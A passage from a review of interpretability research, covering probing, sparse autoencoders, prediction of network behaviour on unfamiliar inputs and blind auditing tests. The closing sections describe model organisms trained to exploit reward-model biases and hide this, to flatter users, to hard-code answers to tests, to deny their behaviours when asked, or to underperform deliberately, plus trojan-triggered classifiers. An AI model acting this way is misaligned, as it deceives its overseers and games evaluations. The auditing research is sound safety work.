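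Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so even a good direction will usually have an ignored part. They apply the test to h₃ in the three-unit network. Once they remove the part that the output weights ignore, swapping in the value from 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so the direction fails the test even though Makelov and colleagues had called it faithful.

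The 1.8 comes from leaving the rest of the direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, the swap gives 5 and h₃ passes. But the direction through h₁ and h₂ then also gives 5. Without rescaling, that direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the 1.8 for h₃. Either way, the test doesn't identify the illusory direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues noted that the labels in their example were somewhat artificial, because rotating the hidden units can exchange the roles of the two directions. They think this is a smaller problem in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

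Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak. The direction that removed 46.7% of the model's preference changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so one that reliably removes almost half of a preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. That is a fair defence of the measurement, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, and Makelov and colleagues don't think it does. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply with Wu, also co-wrote a later version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version kept the word "illusion" and added that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

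Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* how part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping everything. In the three-unit network, they add up exactly. When we go from 1 to 5, h₃ contributes +4, the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise together contributes +4, and the direction in which one rises as the other falls contributes −4, for a total of 4. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state pushes the output in the opposite direction.

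Distributed alignment search often uses an objective that rewards ever larger effects, which favours dormant pathways. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, making its target the effect of replacing the whole input. In fourteen models, this reduced the learned effects at the last state before the output from far above the target to close to it. The size of a learned direction's effect is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that direction. But an effect larger than that of a full replacement doesn't prove that a pathway is dormant. The direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful reduced the model's preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for replacing the whole residual stream.

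Whether any input activates the dormant part matters more for predicting a network's behaviour than the word "illusion" does. No input does so in the three-unit network, because h₂ is zero for every x. Makelov and colleagues define dormancy relative to a particular distribution of inputs, so the hidden unit in f is also dormant as long as the inputs stay between 0 and 56, although 68 activates it. Forcing the silent unit to take another value would show a researcher that it could change the output, but not whether any input makes it do so.

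### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the activations in one layer of the network under study. It passes them through a layer of its own that is wider than the original, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero on any given input. In a common version, training minimises

squared reconstruction error + λ × total activity in the wide layer

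where a larger λ means fewer active units. Each unit in the wide layer has a direction, and the autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up the directions of the active units. Researchers call these units features and interpret each one from the inputs that activate it. They also have to choose how many there are, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this number is distinct from the unknown number of features that the network itself has.

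The features an autoencoder learns depend on the dataset that supplies the activations. For inputs from 0 to 56, the hidden unit in f would give an autoencoder only zeros. A less extreme problem arises when two things always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose a language model represents French text and legal text by perpendicular directions, but in the dataset every French text is a contract and every contract is French. A single feature that combines the two directions reproduces all these activations, and is sparser than two features because only one unit has to be active. If the model is then given a French poem, this feature's closest approximation to the activation is half the French direction plus half the legal one. The squared error is half the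 activation's squared length, and the reconstruction wrongly represents the poem as partly legal text.

This argument rests on how the method works. According to Makelov and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues observed a related effect in 2021, when they found that the examples that activate a single neuron most strongly can suggest conflicting interpretations in different datasets. Some researchers already choose their data with this in mind. *IRIS* (2026), which studies how vision models respond to the orientation of striped patterns, trained its autoencoders on 256 natural images instead of the stripes, to match the kind of image that the models normally process. That seems sensible, though the autoencoders could then miss a feature that only stripes activate.

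An autoencoder can reconstruct its training data well without finding the right features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated artificial activations from known features and trained 200 autoencoders on them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the autoencoders recovered the full set of features. The median similarity between a true feature and its closest match was between 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 means identical and recovery required 0.95. About ten times as many units were active as there should have been. These runs covered only ten of 165 planned settings, all with artificial data, so they may be weak evidence about autoencoders for language models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also lists among the method's known problems that features vary with the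 random seed, so they can differ even when the training data is the same.

### Fitting explanations on wider data

Many of these failures might disappear if researchers fitted their explanations on more varied inputs. For f, adding the input 68 is enough, because the hidden unit's activation on it is 12. Friedman and colleagues expect more varied data to help in some cases. Their plots suggest that the bracket networks use additional directions for deeper nesting, which a simplification based on shallower sentences would discard. Including more deeply nested sentences might preserve those directions. Researchers can also repeat ablations on unfamiliar inputs, where removing a part may have a different effect.

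Neuroscientists have had the same experience with the retina. Early studies used simple bars and grids, and later studies with more natural images produced many new findings. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, as Friedman and colleagues note, so no experiment with bars and grids could have shown what these cells do.

But a simplification can lose what matters about an input even when the sample includes it. Methods that keep the directions with the most variation can drop a rare or weak feature. Suppose a researcher studies f on a sample in which one input in a thousand is 68 and the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 56. The hidden unit's activation has a variance of about 0.14, while the variance of x is about 271. The unit accounts for roughly 0.05% of the total, so even a proxy that keeps 99.9% of the variation can leave it out. That proxy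 would predict 68 for an input of 68, but the network outputs 44.

The researcher could add more large numbers to the sample, but she would need a reason to think they were special. If the bend came at a million instead of 56, adding 68 to the sample would make no difference. Extra data can also make the explanation harder to read, because a proxy fitted to more varied activations may need more dimensions.

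Barez and colleagues still list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems. Friedman and colleagues didn't fit the one-hot proxy to any data, so wider data would not have changed it. They found its error by running it and the original network on more deeply nested inputs and comparing the answers.

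## Internal evidence that predicted behaviour on unseen inputs

A stricter test of an explanation than Friedman and colleagues' comparison is to examine a network's internals only on familiar inputs, predict its behaviour on an unfamiliar kind, and then run it on those inputs. Li and colleagues tried this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using the 270 bracket classifiers in which weight decay favoured nesting at one depth and counting at others.

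### Counting or nesting

The networks were transformers with one to three layers. Each read a string of up to 40 round brackets and either accepted or rejected it. Two rules fit every training string:

- Counting: accept the string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Nesting: accept it if the counts match and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

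Half of the training strings passed both rules, like "(())()", and half failed both, like "()))". The training set had no strings that pass the first rule and fail the second, such as "())(" and "))((())(", and the researchers used 1,000 of these as the test. The longer example has four brackets of each kind but begins with two unmatched closing brackets. A network that counts brackets accepts all 1,000 test strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them all.

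Every network classified at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kinds correctly. On the test strings, the networks fell into three clusters. One accepted almost all the strings and another rejected most of them. The third, with 18 networks, accepted every string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest.

These 18 networks can't have relied on the first symbol alone during training. That heuristic accepts every properly nested string, but also about half of the strings that fail both rules, so it would have scored around 75%. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from an early stage of training, and that the networks later learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seemed to pass through the same stage.

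But a single rule would also explain everything these networks did. The rule is to accept a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening bracket. It gives the right answer on every training string and reproduces the first-symbol pattern on every test string, so no mechanism has to switch on or off between the two sets. The training history gives some support to the leftover-heuristic explanation, but the networks' final answers fit both.

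The clusters are also less uniform than the names of the rules suggest. Sixty-six networks accepted every test string, but only three rejected every one, and only 28 rejected at least 90%. Three-layer networks varied especially widely. A network said to have learned nesting therefore usually rejected most of these strings rather than all of them.

### Heads that track violations

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads at the end of familiar strings, where the network gives its answer. They call a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In "()))", the third and fourth positions are violations. Suppose a head gives the four brackets 5%, 10%, 35% and 40% of its attention, with the rest going to the markers at either end. A threshold of 20% then separates the violations from the other positions.

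A head tracks violations on a string if some attention threshold separates the two kinds of position, regardless of which kind gets more attention. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds.

The hierarchical heads were of two main types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last position is itself a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. Among the networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

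Hierarchical heads were a good sign that a network had learned nesting. Of the two- and three-layer networks that had one on familiar strings, 96% rejected more than half of the test strings. Of the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head. The others may check nesting without one, since Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this while attending equally to every position. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned nesting.

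The 96% figure is hard to judge on its own, because someone who knew only a network's depth and weight decay could also have made a good guess. Li and colleagues therefore compared three predictors on held-out networks. Each score is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Evidence | Random selection of networks | Networks with new training settings |
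|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the best predictor when the researchers held back networks at random. They became almost useless when the researchers held back every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, while the internal evidence kept some of its value. A developer with a new kind of network is in the second situation, where the head-based predictor still ranked about a quarter of the pairs wrongly.

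The general statistics included how far along the string a head's attention was centred and how much of it went to the last tenth of the string. These statistics do not refer to nesting, but they predicted behaviour slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. Although the heads are easier to understand, the prediction did not depend on interpreting them.

### Forming questions in English

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 larger transformers that turned statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network had to produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because these were the same word in every training sentence. The test sentences had a different auxiliary in each role, so the two rules produced different questions. For "My dog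 who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

The researchers searched the first three layers of each network for an attention head that, on at least 80% of familiar sentences, gave the main auxiliary more than 20% of its attention just before the question began. Fifty-nine networks had such a head. Of these, 76% preferred the main-clause rule on the test sentences, and those networks made up 85% of all the networks that preferred it.

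These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 networks, or 67%, preferred the main-clause rule. The proportion was 76% among networks with the head and about 40% among those without it. The head therefore helps predict which rule a network prefers, but much less than the 76% alone suggests.

It is also unclear what the head detects. Li and colleagues call it a "Main Auxiliary-Detecting head", but on familiar sentences a head that detects the first auxiliary would attend to the same word and meet the same definition. The training data therefore don't settle the head's role, just as they don't settle the network's rule. Because the attention pattern fits both rules, the link to the main-clause rule comes from comparing the 79 networks.

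### Removing the heads that predicted the rule

If a hierarchical head helps a network check nesting, disabling it should make the network accept more of the test strings. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any tracking of violations. For this experiment, they classified the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. After the ablation, networks with violation-detecting heads accepted more strings. Networks with sign-matching heads accepted fewer, so they followed the nesting rule more closely without the attention pattern that had predicted they would follow it. The results were the same when Li and colleagues ablated one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

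The reversal depends on how the heads are classified. When Li and colleagues classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablation tended to weaken nesting for both types. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the test strings. The experiment shows that a head can be associated with a rule across many networks while working against it within a network, but not that most of the heads used for the predictions did so.

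Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to check nesting, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. Such a link can help a doctor, even though dyeing a patient's hair would not change the dose she needs. In the question-forming networks, the heads predicted the rule, but ablating them changed the answers by less than one percentage point on average.

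On familiar bracket strings, the ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average. The correlation between its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings was 0.24. A researcher who had tested only familiar strings would have concluded that these attention patterns hardly mattered, and could not have predicted which networks would change most on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues think that the networks may have backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. The correlation may also be low partly because the effects on familiar strings were so small that they varied little.

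### Why the prediction needed sibling networks

Suppose a researcher has one network and only familiar strings. She finds a head that tracks violations and guesses that the network checks nesting. In these experiments her guess would usually be right, but for some heads she would be wrong to think that the head carries out the check. She also wouldn't know how often such guesses succeed. Li and colleagues could work this out because they had sibling networks and already knew how those networks had treated the test strings.

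Comparing the 270 networks with one another could reveal a difference only if it showed up on the strings tested. The researchers chose strings that distinguish counting from nesting, and found the first-symbol pattern because it also showed up on those strings. If all the networks had shared an exception that began at an untested length, the comparison would not have revealed it.

Developers of large language models don't have hundreds of copies to compare. They could train many small models, but they would have to assume that the same heads are associated with the same rules in a large model. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less as models grow.

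A method for image classifiers depends on known cases in a similar way. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare the circuits that a classifier uses for each class in different styles of picture. The classifier scores well if its circuit for a class stays similar from one style to another and differs from its circuits for other classes:

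score = average similarity within a class − average similarity between classes

Among 48 classifiers, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard measures that compare activations. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking becomes reliable as the number of sampled styles grows, but the proof assumes that more accurate classifiers have higher scores. Their evidence for this assumption comes largely from classifiers whose accuracy they had already measured.

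### Checking whether a known mechanism is still at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether each answer from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct, without using sibling networks. They used five tasks for which researchers had already found at least part of the mechanism. They then changed the inputs in ways that left the right method the same, such as translating sentences into another language or adding spelling mistakes.

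Their most successful method is counterfactual simulation. For the task in which Kristi gives a mango to Juana, earlier work had found a part of the model's state that records whether the right name came first or second. The method copies this part from an unfamiliar sentence into familiar sentences that the model completes correctly. If the unfamiliar sentence calls for the first name, the copied part should make the model choose the first name in each familiar sentence, whatever that name is.

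score = insertions that give the expected answer ÷ insertions tried

A high score suggests that the model computed the position as usual, so its answer to the unfamiliar sentence is probably right. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale used for the brackets, this method reached 0.997 when the researchers changed the language of the names task, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence in its answer.

Probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal state served as a comparison. They could use any feature of that state that correlated with correct answers on familiar inputs, even if the model didn't use that feature to find the answers. In one task, the model had to determine whether a price lay between two others. The unfamiliar version changed the currency format, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

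| Method | Familiar prices | Changed currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the last word of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe was the best of these three on familiar prices and the worst after the change. Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten unfamiliar tests, but the model's confidence was a better predictor when the researchers lengthened the prompts in an instruction-following task.

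A causal role wasn't enough to make a feature useful for prediction. Some states in the early layers had strong effects when the researchers swapped them, but were weak predictors of whether an answer was right. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. For example, a state that records the two numbers in 68 + 57 would be the same before a correct answer and a wrong one.

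The method depends on knowing a correct way to do the task and where the model carries it out. It also requires running the model on each unfamiliar input, because the evidence comes from the model's state on that input. It could flag a suspicious answer to 68 + 57 after someone asked the question, but it would not reveal beforehand that the model's behaviour changes at 57. A low score also does not show which rule the model followed instead.

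de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, applied a similar idea to sums written in words. They took 13 language models and identified the 1% of units that contributed most to problems written in digits. The median model solved 87.4% of those problems, but only 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Models tended to do better in English if their circuits for English words and for digits shared more units (a correlation of 0.75).

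The comparison also worked for individual problems. When a model hardly used its digit circuit on a problem written in words, its answer was almost always wrong. When it did use the circuit, its answer was more likely to be right, but not certain to be. Circuit use therefore predicts failure more reliably than success. De Varda and colleagues did not work out what procedure the circuit's units carry out. In the one model where they compared circuit use with the model's uncertainty about the next token, uncertainty predicted errors about as well in English and better in Spanish and Italian.

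### Correlational and causal evidence

Li and colleagues found a useful predictor whose causal role was doubtful, while Huang and colleagues found that causal features predicted best. These results are compatible. Huang and colleagues' probes learned which internal states went with right answers on familiar inputs, and that connection often broke when the inputs changed. Li and colleagues measured the connection between heads and rules in networks they had also tested on the unfamiliar inputs, so their correlation did not have to carry over from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones.

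Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, meaning they judge an account of a network by what it predicts, not by whether its parts correspond to real mechanisms. This is reasonable if the next network resembles those already tested. With a new architecture or kind of input, a researcher needs some reason to expect the correlation to continue. Knowing how the network works could provide one, but an ablation on familiar inputs may not.

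### Predicting a particular failure

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a mechanism to predict a specific mistake. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model's input is tokens, which don't directly give the length of a line, so it has to keep count of the characters. It compares this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate the remaining space, then checks whether the next word fits. In one prompt, the limit was 50 characters and the last line had 42. Adding a space and the word "aluminum" would have brought it to 51, and the model correctly predicted a new line with 79% probability.

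Some attention heads measure a line's length by looking back from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on a wider range of texts and found that in code diffs they sometimes looked back to "@@", which separates sections of a diff. This suggested that "@@" in ordinary prose might make the model start counting from the wrong place.

The researchers put "@@" into the aluminum prompt while keeping the line length the same. The heads attended to it as predicted, and the model no longer predicted the line break. They also inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions. With most pairs, a new line usually remained the most likely continuation. The few that disrupted it strongly were mostly symbols used in code, such as ">>". Pairs that distracted the heads more tended to have larger effects. Inserting "@@" also misled the model when the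 researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

This prediction specified an input, a failure and a reason, and it required no population of similar models. It relied on the assumption that the heads would treat "@@" in prose as they did in records of code, which the attention measurements then supported. The clue came from running the model on more varied text, so a study confined to prose would probably have missed it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes using internal evidence to generate targeted tests like this one, but notes that failures of generalisation are still difficult to detect.

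One successful prediction doesn't show that the account of the mechanism holds for all inputs. Gurnee and colleagues found that, for lines of up to 150 characters, the model's representations of character counts lie on a twisting curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a later line-breaking experiment in which a helix accounted for 69% of the variation in a model's representations of counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300.

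### Changing which rule a network learns

Internal evidence can also help a researcher to influence the rule during training. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning for cases in which the examples fit both a wanted rule and an unwanted one. The researcher finds a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept she doesn't want the model to rely on. Throughout fine-tuning, she removes the part of each activation that lies along that direction:

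new activation = h − (h · d) d

Here h is the original activation, d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h · d measures how far h extends along d. Since the concept is unavailable, training has to reduce the errors in some other way. She stops removing the concept when training ends.

In the small network that computes w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂, this can change the learned rule without changing the examples. In every training example, the second input was both twice the first and the correct output. If the researcher holds the first input at zero during training, w₁ stays at its starting value of zero and w₂ settles at 1. When she restores the first input, the network still fits every example, but for the inputs 5 and 0 it gives 0, whereas the network trained by ordinary gradient descent gave 2.

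A related method uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a developer can add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. The model then doesn't have to move in that direction to fit the data, so it is less likely to keep the trait when the developer removes the vector.

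Neither approach needs sibling networks or examples of the unfamiliar inputs, but the researcher has to recognise the unwanted concept and find a direction that represents it. She also has to know which rule she wants. If she held the second input at zero instead of the first, the small network would end with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, and would give 10 for the inputs 5 and 0. She can't work out from the training examples which input to remove, because the network fits them perfectly either way.

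## Blind tests in which investigators searched for a rule known to the experimenters

In a blind test, experimenters choose a rule, train a network on it, and give the network to investigators without telling them the rule. The investigators study its behaviour, its internals or both, and then state what they think the rule is. This is the nearest anyone has come to checking an answer to the quus question, because the experimenters can compare the investigators' answer with the rule they chose.

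The answer key records the rule that the experimenters intended, and the network may have learned a different one. Suppose they train a network on quus, but few of the examples contain 55 or 56, and the network starts answering 5 when a number reaches 55 rather than 57. An investigator tries a few dozen sums and reports a threshold of 60, which is neither the intended one nor the learned one. Under the key, 57 would count as correct and 55 as wrong, even though the network learned 55.

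### An image network and its template

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper reviews two blind tests he set in February 2023. He thought interpretability researchers too often chose networks and tasks that suited their methods, so he chose the tasks himself. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn attempted both.

The first network sorted MNIST's handwritten digits into two classes, 0 and 1, by a secret rule. Casper's hints were that the rule was simple, that the network got 95.58% of test images right, and that one particular image of a handwritten 1 might help.

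Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, plotted the activations of a 200-unit layer along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the arms. They then generated images that strongly activated each unit. Some looked like a 1 and others like its negative, with light and dark swapped. When they added the hint image to the plot, it landed at the far end of one arm, and its negative lay in the direction of the other.

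They proposed a rule based on how similar an image is to this template:

similarity = sum over all pixels of image × (template − ½)

An image belongs to class 0 if its similarity falls in a middle range, and to class 1 otherwise. Casper had in fact used distance, the sum of the differences between each pixel and the matching pixel in the template. Images at a medium distance went into class 0 and the rest into class 1. The two rules are nearly the same. If black is 0 and white is 1, an image pixel with value x differs from a black template pixel by x and from a white one by 1 − x. For a template with no grey pixels, adding these up gives

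distance = number of white pixels in the template − 2 × similarity

so a middle range of similarity is also a middle range of distance. The real template has some grey pixels, which makes the match approximate. Casper confirmed that the solution was correct.

The investigators also tested their account of the mechanism. They identified 48 units that detected the 1 and 31 that detected its negative, and considered the other 121 useless. When they held the 31 units at their lowest values, the network did no better than chance on images resembling the negative, but its answers for images resembling the 1 hardly changed. They then replaced the activations of all 200 units with activations from other images that their account treated as equivalent, and 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

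Finding the rule didn't require examining the network's internals. Casper admits that his hint allowed one person to find it just by playing with the network, although he is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn learned from the internals how the network applied the rule.

### A transformer without a short rule

The second network was a one-layer transformer that read two numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs. His secret rule keeps a score, z, that starts at zero:

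1. If x² is less than 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² is less than 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Divide the whole-number part of x^1.5 by 8, add the remainder to z, and subtract 5.
4. If y is less than 133 − x and z is below −3, add 5.5.
5. Answer 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

For 68 and 57, the first condition fails and the second holds, so z is −2. The whole-number part of 68^1.5 is 560, which leaves no remainder, so step 3 lowers z to −7. Step 4 raises it to −1.5 because 57 is less than 65, and the answer is 0.

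Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover this procedure. They found that the network made little use of attention. With each head's attention fixed at its average, it gave the same answer as before for 92.9% of pairs. This simplified network in effect stores a number for each x and another for each y, adds the two, and checks whether the total passes a threshold. It does this twice, with different stored numbers, and answers 1 only if both totals pass.

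The investigators concluded that the network had memorised its training pairs in a compressed form and filled in the other pairs by interpolating from similar ones. They argued that it had not learned Casper's formulas, so nobody could feasibly read them off the weights. The stored numbers, four lists of 114, still amount to a rule. It is far shorter than a list of 12,769 separate answers but much longer than Casper's five steps.

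Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He took the result as evidence against the idea that networks generally learn neat programs like the clock for modular addition. He also wanted to know why the network made mistakes only near the curved boundaries between regions of 0s and 1s, when it had learned the irregular stripes from step 3 well. This may be partly because step 3 depends only on x, so the network can record even an irregular pattern by storing one value for each x, whereas the position of a curve depends on both inputs.

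The table compares the two challenges. The 95.6% is for test images.

| Share of the network's answers that match | Image network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Casper's secret rule | 95.6% | 98.6% |
| The investigators' description | 96.2% | 91.5% |

The secret rule would probably improve Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's predictions of the transformer's behaviour, although they did not expect it to. It matches more of the network's answers than their two thresholds do. Even when they applied the thresholds to the full network's activations instead of the simplified version's, the thresholds matched 97.4% of the answers. But the secret rule mispredicts the network on all of the roughly 180 pairs where the network makes a mistake, and it does not reveal the stored numbers. Someone who knew only the rule would predict nearly every answer but misunderstand how the network produced it.

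MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a later competition with a narrower task. Its image classifiers contained trojans, planted triggers that make a network give a particular answer. Entrants produced images to help people recognise each trigger from a list of eight. The existing record was 49% correct, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and one of the four successful entries beat it. Having the right trigger on a list makes the search much easier, and nobody has such a list for an unplanned exception like the one in quus.

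### A hidden objective in a language model

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind test with a language model, which they called an auditing game. According to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this. A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training, in place of human judges. If it scores some feature of an answer too highly, the other model can get higher scores by adding that feature, whether or not it helps the user.

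*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the teams found the objective by inspecting active features.

An investigator who can search the training data can read about the rule, which is easier than inferring it. Anthropic later reproduced the model using the same three stages of training, starting with documents that described 52 biases of reward models. Attempts to expose the reproduced model's rule through prompting alone failed.

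The 52 biases also fit more than one rule, since the model could have learned 52 separate habits or a general aim of pleasing reward models. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* reports that tests on out-of-distribution inputs support the general aim. If so, an investigator who identified only a few of the habits would have missed most of the rule.

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* used AI agents instead. A single agent with chat, a search tool for the training data, and interpretability tools succeeded in 13% of runs. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search tool were both key to success. One agent, for example, used interpretability to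 hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. The success rates may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents.

### Prompts, leaked training data and internals

Testing tools on one model can't show which of them work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, others from documents that described it. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using two methods. The combinations of behaviour, training data and method gave 56 models.

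An AI agent investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them correctly described the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used only the target's outputs. The best used a second AI model to write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text rather than chat, and raised success to 58.0%. Making the target write the user's messages gave 53.2%, and choosing the first words of its answers gave 51.6%.

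Tools that read or changed activations had mixed effects. The table shows the average change in success when the agent had one of five such tools in addition to chat.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confessing | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples of evasive answers | less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
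| Conversations | Confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

Access to the internals clearly helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about AI governance prompted it to ask the right questions. With two of the output-based tools, though, it found this in 15 runs. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent never worked out its significance. The scores therefore depend on the investigator as well as the tool. The agent here was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a better investigator might get more out of the same features.

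The output-based tools may have succeeded by getting models to leak their training data rather than by working out a rule from behaviour. Continuing plain text worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because it led them to reproduce something like those documents. When the model that favoured Anthropic researchers had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. A network trained on small sums could leak only small sums, which fit plus and quus equally well.

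Prompting can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 game in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### How good the answer keys are

Investigators can appear to fail when the planted behaviour is weak or absent. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and much more often than Qwen3-14B, the ordinary model used as a control. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the intended behaviour more strongly than Llama did without the extra training, but that is a lower standard. If a model barely shows its documented behaviour, an investigator who reports something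 else may be describing the model accurately.

Even when the behaviour is strong, the way the experimenters planted it may make it unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model. Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training in 61 models, each with about a billion parameters. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks with four methods that use the models' internals.

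How well these methods worked depended heavily on how the model had acquired the quirk. They often did worse when the researchers had built the quirk into one stage of the model's original training than when they had added it afterwards. They usually did much worse on a further set of models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Few other patterns held across quirks, methods and types of model. Unplanned rules arise from ordinary training, so the harder cases are probably a better guide to them.

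*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes stricter standards for model organisms, which are models with a planted behaviour. The model should keep its other abilities, and its outputs and activations should look natural. The paper lists Marks and colleagues' game among earlier studies that reported only how often the model showed the planted behaviour.

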